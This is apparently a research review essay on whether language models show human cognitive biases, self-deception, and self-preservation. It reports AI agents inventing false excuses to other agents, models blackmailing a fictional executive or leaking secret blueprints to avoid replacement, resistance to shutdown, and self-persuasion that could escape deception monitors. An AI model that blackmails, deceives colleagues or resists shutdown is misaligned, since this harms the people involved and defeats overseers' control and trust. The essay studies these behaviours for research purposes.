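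The findings on anchoring seem to conflict, perhaps because the models had to estimate different things. Jhang asked about facts and gave the models anchors, numbers 1.5 times too high or too low that supposedly came from a random-number generator. The estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved. Kraishan's scenarios asked for managerial estimates that no one could look up, and irrelevant numbers did affect those. On Jhang's scale, where 0 means the anchors have no effect and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchors do, gpt-oss-120B scored about 0.04 on the facts. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, perhaps because it had learned too few of the answers.

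Jhang found another reversal when testing for hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. When Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and asked them to set it aside, their estimates were slightly lower than the ones they gave without knowing it, as if they had over-corrected.

### Judgements about causes

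Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models 11 causal reasoning tasks that 48 New York University students had done for an earlier study, so the models' answers can be compared with people's. In each task, either of two independent causes can produce an effect, as rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn.

Suppose the lawn is wet. Finding out that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This is known as explaining away, and its size is

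P(rain, given a wet lawn and the sprinkler off) − P(rain, given a wet lawn and the sprinkler on).

It was only about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. Suppose instead that no one has looked at the lawn. Whether the sprinkler was on should then not affect an estimate of whether it rained, because the two causes are independent. The students still let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other, but most models did not.

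To find out what assumptions lay behind these answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted them with a formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

Each C is 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. Each m is the strength of a cause, and b is the chance that something the task didn't mention produces the effect. With b at 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, one cause makes the effect 82% likely and two make it 96% likely. Most models gave more weight to the stated causes, and less to unmentioned ones, than the students did. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost treated the stated causes as the only ones.

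It is unclear whether the models were right about that. The instructions left open whether other causes were possible, and outside a laboratory they usually are. Explaining away and the independence of the causes do have a clear standard, however. Most models came closer to it than the students did, so learning from human text had not given them these errors.

When the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the prompts, many models explained away less and more often let one cause affect their judgement of the other. This made their judgements more like the students', though asking the models to reason step by step largely restored the explaining away.

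### Whether the models remember the puzzles

The Linda problem and the two gambles appear in many textbooks and web pages, often with both the usual human answer and the correct one. A model that gives either answer may be repeating its training text.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev, which returns choices and probabilities instead of conversation. Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly 500 times out of 500. After the researchers edited the problem without changing its logic, Jev was wrong 500 times out of 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Testing only the classic version would have suggested that Jev was immune to the fallacy. In a follow-up with 30 conjunction tasks, it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 responses.

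Familiar wording can also make a model look more human than it is. In a classic framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, a shift in the same direction as people's. In an edited version, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev is a specialised product, so these numbers may not carry over to chatbots, but the method can be used on any model.

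The easiest defence is to change the details of the scenarios. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) used 220 scenarios, written with psychologists, that had gaps for names, jobs and numbers. A program filled the gaps in 25 ways, and the researchers gave the models each version with five levels of background detail. They collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with bias, depending on the model and the bias, and larger models generally gave fewer such answers.

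Those percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the researchers report no human group for comparison. The scoring is also debatable. In one example, the choice is between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the certain 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but preferring the certain amount can be rational under expected utility theory. Bini and colleagues counted a similar preference as rational. In another example, a model must guess which of two people is a therapist, the one in overalls or the one in a dress shirt. Choosing the person in the shirt counts as bias, although clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

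Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested whether models show anchoring only because they remember the original experiment. In that experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo ran this version as a check but left it out of the totals. The main tests asked about other groups, such as French-speaking countries, and some also used different pairs of numbers. The six models were small and old, but most of their estimates still moved towards the anchor, so memory of the original experiment can't be the whole explanation for anchoring.

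A model can still recognise a type of puzzle when the details are new. Dettki and colleagues replaced even the names of the causes and effects with strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning hardly changed, which is hard to explain by memory of particular examples. But no people answered those versions, and Jhang's new questions about Linda-like characters were not given to a matched human group either. The most convincing test would give the same new questions to current models and to people, and vary the wording for both.

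A human comparison group can show whether a model makes the same errors as people, but it doesn't answer the objection by itself, because people and a model can give the same answer to a famous puzzle for different reasons. Some of the models' errors plainly differ from people's, at least in size. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and all three chose the first answer on the list 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

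### Moral choices and the effect of post-training

Moral dilemmas provide the clearest case of a bias that is stronger in models than in people. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, PNAS, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, they also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to less harm.

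Unlike people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so the wording of a question can reverse their advice. A model may advise against staying when someone asks "Should I stay?" and against leaving when someone in the same position asks "Should I leave?" The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, which makes it less likely that the biases come from memorised philosophy examples.

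They then compared models with and without post-training and concluded that the biases probably came from turning the models into chatbots. Developers want an assistant to be careful, and a tendency to advise against action may be a side effect. If so, an omission bias that resembles the human one, and is even stronger, need not come from the human writing in the training text.

Other comparisons suggest that different biases have different sources. Kraishan cites an experiment in which post-training introduced decision biases that the base model lacked, and another in which errors of intuition common in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Anchoring can occur without post-training. The six models Valencia-Clavijo tested included GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are base models. A simple explanation for anchoring in these two is that a number in the prompt makes similar numbers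 more likely to come next.

### Whether bias changes under mental load

People tend to rely more on intuition when their minds are busy, so a model that reproduced human judgement in the fuller, functional sense should show larger biases in the same circumstances. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with a matched human group of 1,648 people, who talked to a chatbot and then made a decision. Some first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare a series of artists by fee, rating and number of shows, with each artist described relative to earlier ones, and remember the last artist's details.

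The harder conversation made two framing effects stronger. The researchers measured bias with Cohen's h, which expresses the gap between two percentages on a scale from 0 to 3.14. The effect of framing a risky choice rose from 0.21 to 0.73, and the effect of mentioning the environment in a choice between car and public transport rose from 0.23 to 0.57. Status quo bias, people's preference for an existing arrangement, did not grow.

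Pilli and Nallur then asked models to play the participants, and gave the models each participant's demographic details and conversation up to the decision. With the plainest instructions, GPT-4.1 matched the human results in nine of 12 comparisons on whether a bias was present. In the other three, it showed a bias that people didn't. It also exaggerated the size of biases. In a choice between two college jobs, status quo bias after the easy conversation was 0.46 in people and 2.78 in GPT-4.1.

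The models were worse at reproducing the effect of mental load. Pilli and Nallur compared how much each of the six biases changed under load in people with how much it changed in a model. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was 0.60, rising to 0.77 when the prompt told it to be highly susceptible to bias. For GPT-5 with the plain prompt it was −0.77, so its biases tended to grow where people's shrank. With only six decisions to compare, these correlations are all statistically uncertain, and they don't support Pilli and Nallur's conclusion that the models reproduced the human interaction between load and bias. Replacing the participants' replies with random text hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4.1's predictions, which suggests that it wasn't detecting signs of strain in what people wrote.

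Another way to make a model behave more like people is to train it on human behaviour, as Centaur's developers did in a paper published in *Nature* in 2025. Because the model might have memorised its training tasks, they also tested it on altered ones. One test kept the structure of a known task but changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets, and another used three slot machines where the training data had only two. Centaur still predicted people's choices well.

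Centaur's critics point out that it succeeds even without the right instructions. It probably relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, which a model can learn without understanding the task. Even at its best, Centaur shows how closely a model can match people when trained to do so, and is little evidence that an ordinary chatbot has picked up the same biases from text.

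### Attempts to remove the biases

When Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the models to think like an investor who follows expected utility theory, rational answers rose by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers to the prospect theory questions by about 29%. Perhaps describing what people usually do prompted the models to do the same.

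Huang and colleagues also found that prompts meant to counter bias lowered accuracy on questions of judgement by 4.4%, but made the models much less likely to favour an answer because of its place in the list. Steering the models' internal activity worked better. It cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, though in Qwen it also lowered scores on some tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points.

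Averaging several guesses often improves one person's estimate, so Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of a single answer. On questions about events the model knew had happened, where the correct probability was 100%, this raised gpt-oss-120B's error by about 11 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

Many current models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and psychologists generally expect deliberation to weaken biases in people. Kraishan found no sign of this in models. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered at once, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. However, the reasoning varied little in length. Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed up to 8,192 tokens, or pieces of text, but averaged at most 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. Telling models to restate every number in the question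 reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only from about 0.16 to 0.15.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, did find a benefit from reasoning. They had models haggle over second-hand goods and told some sellers to open with a high price. As buyers, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less swayed by this tactic than ordinary models were. The two findings may be compatible, because an opening price, unlike an irrelevant number, is a clue to what the seller will accept, and a buyer can reason about whether it is a bluff. Warning the buyer about the tactic helped only modestly. On a scale where 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the most the buyer should accept, a high opening price lowered GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to −0.41, and a warning raised it to −0.35.

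## Tests for self-justification and self-deception

Unlike anchoring and framing, which affect people who have no stake in the answer, self-deception involves wanting one answer to be true. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that cigarettes kill. Instead of quitting, he finds fault with the evidence or reminds himself of a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90.

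### What would count as self-deception

Philosophers define self-deception in two main ways. On the strict definition, which Donald Davidson did much to develop, a smoker deceives himself if he believes that cigarettes are killing him and, because he believes it, brings himself to believe that they aren't. He still believes the truth but hides it from himself. This makes self-deception much like lying to someone else, and it is hard to see how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived.

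On the looser definition, which Alfred Mele defends, the smoker can deceive himself without ever having believed the truth. He wants smoking to be safe, so he scrutinizes evidence that it's harmful more than evidence that it's safe, and he ends up with a false belief that the evidence doesn't support.

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that evolution might have favoured self-deception because it helps people deceive others. People are good at spotting the signs of a lie, such as nervousness, and someone who believes his own false story shows fewer of them.

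A language model could in principle meet either definition. To meet the strict one, it would have to represent the truth internally, in a way that still affected some of its behaviour, yet reach the opposite conclusion even in private reasoning. Something that works like a wish would also have to keep the truth out of that reasoning. Finding the right answer inside a model isn't enough to show self-deception, because models fail to use much of what they have learned.

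The looser definition is easier to test, because researchers can keep the evidence the same and change only what the model stands to gain. Suppose a model reliably prefers writing poems to filling in spreadsheets. If it accepts a flimsy memo saying nobody needs the spreadsheet any more, but rejects an equally flimsy memo saying nobody needs the poem, its preference has biased its judgement. To support Trivers's proposal, researchers would need to show that a model misleads itself more when it has someone to convince, and that this makes it more convincing.

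Deceiving other people needs a separate test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent to mislead and achieve some objective. It gives the hypothetical example of a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in it favours concealment.

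Shkolnikov compares two false reports to detect a real preference for misleading people. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood is responding to the advantage. Researchers could test for self-deception by applying the same comparison to a model's private conclusions.

### Essays for and against Putin

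The best-known experiment on self-justification in a language model copies a famous 1959 social psychology study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who had people do a boring task and then tell the next participant that it was interesting. As Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues recount in *Cognitive Dissonance*, people paid $1 for the lie tended to decide that the task had been interesting, while people paid $20 did not.

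Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict. Twenty dollars is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but one dollar isn't, so the person paid one dollar removes the conflict by changing their opinion of the task. Later experimenters varied choice instead of money. They had people write an essay against their own view and reminded some that they were free to refuse. Someone who writes under orders can blame the order, so the theory predicts that people who were reminded they could refuse will change their minds more.

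*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin would change how GPT-4o rated him. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 on a statistics topic, the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the prompt said that the model could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions of Putin. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales. The ratings were higher after a favourable essay (*d* = 2.16) and lower after an unfavourable one (*d* = 1.80) than after the statistics essay.

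The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half of the prompts offered the choice as before, and half demanded a particular essay. The table gives the average rating of Putin in each group, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
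| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin groups had a *d* of 3.23 when the model was ordered to write the essay and 4.18 when it had a nominal choice. Compared with the group that wrote about statistics, choice added 0.29 to the effect of a favourable essay and 0.27 to the effect of an unfavourable one. Without that comparison, choice seems to matter more for the favourable essays, because the wording that offered a choice also raised the ratings slightly after the statistics essay.

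Repeated runs of a single model inflate *d*. A *d* of 4 would be implausibly large in a study of people, where one review of this kind of experiment put the typical effect at 0.81. The gap between the two averages is more informative, and it grew by about a third, from 1.76 to 2.32.

Much of the change in ratings occurs because a page of praise for Putin earlier in the conversation makes more praise likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of their result, including the large shift when the model was ordered to write the essay. But the essay was in the conversation whether or not the model had a choice, so its presence alone can't explain why choice made a difference. Differences in the essays' quality or positivity apparently don't explain it either. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays on both, and the effect of choice hardly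 changed when they took those ratings into account.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a human-like drive towards consistency and "some functional analog to the human sense of self", though they deny that this implies consciousness. Daryl Bem's work from the 1960s suggests a less dramatic explanation. He argued that people in these experiments may feel no discomfort and may simply infer their attitude from what they did, as they would infer anyone else's.

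Suppose, with invented numbers, that admirers of Putin agree to write in his favour 80% of the time and his critics 40% of the time. A voluntary essay then doubles the odds that its writer is an admirer. If everyone obeys an order to write, an ordered essay does not change the odds. A model could learn this inference from human text and, as the persona account would predict, apply it to the Assistant. Choice would then have an effect without any wish causing it, so the effect would not be self-deception on either definition.

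### The critics, and doubts about the human effect

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) reports three replications of the first study in which the model sometimes wrote the essay, as before, and sometimes received it in the user's message. The model's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every case. Cummins and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to context rather than dissonance, because a person who reads someone else's essay has done nothing that needs justifying.

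Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their data mainly confirm the part of the explanation that Lehr and colleagues had already accepted. The critics' more general argument does apply to choice, because an offer of choice is also text in the conversation, and small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output. *Reply to Cummins et al.* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) answers that Lehr's team had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and that the charge of treating it as a person was therefore unfair. The team also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

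Polite requests and blunt demands differ in more than how much choice they give the model, so it would help to test many wordings of each. It would also help to vary the choice in the same way when the user supplies the essay. If the wording mattered just as much for an essay the model hadn't written, the effect would have little to do with the model justifying its own conduct.

Other studies of dissonance in models are inconclusive. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes people simulated by a language model. Some followed a researchers' procedure based on Festinger's theory, Bem's theory or a third theory that people mainly protect a good opinion of themselves. A minimal version with no such procedure showed no attitude change in any condition. The effect therefore doesn't appear every time a language model plays a person, although playing a character is a different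 task from answering as the Assistant.

Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, gave three models about 200 scenarios meant to create dissonance, and reported that the models contradicted themselves and rationalized heavily to soften the contradictions. Another model scored the responses, and one of its scales gave higher marks to more elaborate justifications. Chatbots explain themselves at length on most subjects, so these results are weak evidence of dissonance.

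The human effect that GPT-4o seems to copy is in doubt. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees, either under instruction or after a reminder that they could refuse. A comparison group wrote about other topics. The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinion of the policy (*d* = −0.03). Writing the arguments did have an effect, as students who wrote them after the reminder ended up more favourable to the policy than the comparison group did (*d* = 0.26).

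Dissonance may still explain that shift. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the comparison group, as Festinger would expect. But in an exploratory analysis of those who had a choice, the more conflicted students were less favourable to the policy. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

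Some psychologists defend the role of choice. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student said they had felt, and found that feeling free did make a difference. However, the students answered that question after giving their opinion of the policy, and those who had come to agree with it may have remembered writing about it as more voluntary than it felt at the time. The replication team replied to its commentators in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) and, according to Buttlar and colleagues, objected that such explanations came only after the results were known.

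GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the students in the largest study. Lehr and colleagues call a shift under orders atypical of people and take the effect of choice as the sign of something human, but in the replication, students under orders shifted as much as those given a choice. GPT-4o may have learned from its training text how people are supposed to behave in such experiments, or how people interpret one another's choices. In either case it would be matching human writing about people, which doesn't require it to share a human need for consistency.

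### Conclusions that come before the reasons

When a reasoning model writes out its private reasoning before it answers, researchers can compare the reasons it states with what actually changed its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) made this comparison for three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions in algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge.

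Each model answered every question without help and again with hints pointing to each option in turn. A hint could be attributed to an expert, presented as the model's own earlier answer, or placed in a label that looked hidden. Suppose a model chooses A without a hint but chooses B when told that an expert favours B, and its argument for B never mentions the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning. If the expert instead favours A, the model gives the same answer with or without the hint, which they call aligned. The written reasoning can look equally sound in both cases.

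They then trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to tell these cases apart. They left out cases where the reasoning openly mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted motivated answers about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of the reasoning. A probe applied at the end did better than GPT-5 nano.

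Other probes predicted which answer the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, they were right more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, even though the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint. Their accuracy was high at the start, close to chance in the middle and high again near the end, as if the models returned to the hint just before answering.

This is good evidence that the written reasons can leave out what changed the answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed in advance, because a probe might succeed by detecting that the model can't answer the question unaided, which also makes the model more likely to follow a hint. The results fit this explanation, since the models followed hints least often on algebra problems, which they could solve, and much more often on common-sense questions.

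There is also no sign that a wish shaped the answer. Following an expert is often sensible, and the fault is in presenting the answer as independent thought. Whether that is dishonest depends on what the model can detect about itself. It could mention the expert's opinion, which is in its input, but it may have no way to observe that the opinion changed its answer.

### Invented reasons in people and models

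People also have difficulty identifying what influenced their choices. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered when the researchers asked.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most swaps went unnoticed, and people readily explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone invents an explanation, without meaning to deceive, for something whose real cause they can't observe. Confabulation differs from self-deception because the person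 needn't want the explanation to be true. For example, a shopper who says they chose the stockings on the right because they are better made has no particular reason to hope that they are.

A simple game shows how a model can confabulate too. A user tells it to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". Shkolnikov points out that this isn't evidence that the model chose 7 earlier. If researchers replay the game with every step up to that question identical and allow randomness only in the final answer, the model can give different numbers. It would then be reporting a choice it never made. A model may also come up with an explanation for its earlier behaviour only when asked, and that alone doesn't make the explanation a lie.

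Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, used a method similar to the trick with the photographs. Ou altered the internal activity of six open reasoning models as they read a request for a haiku, so that a model asked to write about a cellphone would act as if it had been asked to write about a quark. When asked to quote the request, the models named the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 poems were about the planted topic.

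Warnings barely helped. Some told the model to reread the request and others named the true topic, but fewer than 5% of the resulting poems were about the true topic alone. Ou looked more closely at the reasoning of one model, R1-Qwen-7B. In 29% of the cases with a warning, it made up a story about the user to explain the mismatch. When one user asked for a poem about blockchain and the planted topic was mitochondria, the model reasoned that "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and wrote about mitochondria anyway. Such stories became more common as the warnings became more explicit, rising from 8% after a vague warning to 46% after one that named the true topic. In the other 71% of cases, the model kept to the planted topic without a story.

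The resemblance to human confabulation is strong, but the true request was still in the text that the models were reading, while the people in Johansson's experiment no longer had the first photograph to look at. The evidence for self-deception in the strict sense is weak, even though the model sometimes states the truth and then acts against it. Ou's alteration created the false belief and apparently kept it in place, and nothing suggests that the model preferred mitochondria. Ou suggests that training to be a helpful assistant shapes the stories, which tend to be polite about the user's supposed mistake, but did not test this. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often a model confabulates when nobody has tampered with it.

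### Agents with something to hide

In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), the models did have an interest to defend, though it was someone else's. The paper simulates an office where AI agents assign work on behalf of employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different projects, one of which involves working with Bob. Private messages show that both women want to avoid him because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents have instructions to keep private matters private, but the agent running the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

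The agents have no instructions to lie. Alice's agent can disclose the reason, refuse to give one, accept the project with Bob or invent an excuse. The messages also show that Alice is unprepared for the project that doesn't include Bob, so any claim that she is especially well suited to it is false.

Taraz and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each of seven open-weight models, for a total of 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of the 135 made false claims or offered a true consideration as if it were their real reason. The 135 results aren't independent, because the two agents in each run used the same model and influenced each other. In their private reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false. For example, an agent might note that Alice feels unprepared, decide that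 her experience is broadly relevant, and tell the others that she is a good fit.

Alice's agents misled the other agents, apparently because she wanted to avoid Bob. In another version, a colleague, George, asks Alice for a meeting at the same time as Bob's first project meeting, which gives her agents a possible excuse to miss Bob's. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agents treated George's request as non-binding and didn't cite it. This is close to the comparison Shkolnikov recommends, because the facts about George stayed the same and only how useful a falsehood would be changed.

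It is harder to say whether the agents also deceived themselves. Of the experiments on reasoning models described here, this one comes closest to the looser definition, because the agents had evidence against a claim and an interest in accepting it. The interest was Alice's, but people also deceive themselves to protect someone else. The experiment lacks a measure of what the same model concludes when nothing is at stake. If the model normally judges that Alice is a poor fit, and changes its mind only when she needs an excuse, the interest has biased its judgement.

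The private reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced the claim. A model that has learned to avoid lying might write a justification because it is about to say something doubtful, much as the models given hints wrote arguments for answers they had taken from an expert. Its argument that the claim is not false would then be another invented reason. Taraz and colleagues acknowledge that motivated reasoning weakens the case for deception in the strict sense, which requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. They instead define deception by its effect on the listener, and the other employees are misled whether or not the model knows its claim is false.

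The office also has the audience that Trivers's proposal requires. Developers can read a chatbot's private reasoning, which might give away a lie as a nervous voice does in a person, and they may use a second model to look for plans to deceive. An agent whose reasoning admits that its claim is false is easy to catch, but one that first persuades itself that the claim is true may escape detection. If developers trained models to avoid openly deceptive reasoning, they might accidentally favour agents that persuade themselves. Researchers could test this by checking whether such agents escape detection more often and whether they become more common after that training.

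## Tests for self-preservation and the pursuit of power

The agents in the simulated office misled their colleagues to protect Alice and Carol. In other experiments, researchers test whether a model acts in its own interest by telling it that someone is about to shut it down or replace it, or by giving it a chance to gain control of something. Some models have blackmailed fictional executives or interfered with their own shutdown. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, and they make different predictions about when it should occur.

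### Four explanations

The model may have learned human motives from human writing. People fear death and want some control over their lives, and a model that writes like them might act on the same concerns. If so, a model trained on no text about AI should still try to save itself. It should also do so when its survival serves no other goal, since people still avoid danger after finishing their life's work.

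The model may instead have learned to imitate the rebellious machines of fiction, which usually resist when they discover a plan to switch them off. If so, text about AI influences this behavior more than text about people does. Self-preservation should be strongest when the situation resembles the plot of such a story, and training on stories about well-behaved machines should weaken it.

The instrumental explanation doesn't require any imitation. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces it to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, protect its goal from changes, gather resources and become more efficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. Suppose that a system will achieve its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if it doesn't. It has a reason to resist shutdown when

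(p − q) × V > c

where V is the value it places on the goal and c is the cost of resisting, including any weight it gives to harming people.

Omohundro's example was a chess program. Switching it off in the middle of a game leaves it no chance of winning, so a program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on. If a better program with the same goal would take over the game, switching the first one off makes a win more likely, and that reason disappears. Under the instrumental explanation, a model will therefore resist being switched off only as far as resisting helps its goal.

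Power is useful for a similar reason, because it gives a system more options. Suppose a system can still reach nine of ten possible outcomes if it stays on, and switching it off leads to the tenth. If each outcome is equally likely to be the system's goal, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a mathematical version of this argument, which shows that the best strategies tend to involve seeking power in environments with certain symmetries.

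Finally, the test may have left the model little else to do. Researchers who want to observe a rare behaviour often remove the alternatives, so a model that takes the only useful action available may just be solving the problem it was given. If so, the behaviour should become rare in tests that offer an honest alternative and in realistic work.

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a model might reason about its own usefulness because machines in stories do.

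### The blackmail scenarios

In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that handled email at a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day, and that the executive was having an affair. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement had different goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

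The researchers then tested the two pressures separately. In one version, they removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement. In another, they kept the conflict but guaranteed that nobody would replace the model, and a supposed rival company asked the model for secret defence blueprints. The table shows how often six of the models blackmailed the executive or leaked the blueprints.

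| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as the instrumental explanation predicts. It blackmailed the executive to stop a successor with different goals, but never to stop one with the same goals. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way. It also blackmailed the executive in the threat-only version, where the emails said the successor had the same priorities and was better at the job, so Alex's work would have continued without it.

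Some of the models' written reasoning expressed doubt about the claim about the successor's priorities, which would give the models an instrumental reason to resist. Other reasoning simply stated that "self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects that an inherent desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up all contributed, but says it is unclear how much each did.

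The design of the test mattered. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody senior could be reached. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They report that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak, partly because a choice between harm and failure may have tested problem-solving instead.

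But the design can't be the whole explanation. In control versions with neither a threat nor a conflict, the models saw similarly sensitive information and none of them blackmailed anyone. A model under threat could also accept its replacement, as GPT-4o usually did.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This is weak evidence against the fiction explanation. A model that was only acting out a story might make threats more freely when nothing was at stake, but a model that recognises a test of its conduct has a reason to behave well.

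### Anthropic's explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three possible sources of the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, might not have prepared Claude for the unfamiliar role of an agent with email and other tools, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

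The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Harmful behaviour fell when they improved the examples in the safety training, and also when they changed the model's expectations about AI without altering its later training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, then improved the model's conduct further. It also improved a version that had received neither of the earlier changes, so the researchers ruled out the other two sources.

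That last step is less convincing because the experiment used harmlessness exercises for reinforcement learning, so it could not show whether rewards for completing maths or coding tasks have the opposite effect. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade Research, an independent safety lab, suspect that such rewards might, because a model rewarded mainly for correct answers may learn to work around obstacles.

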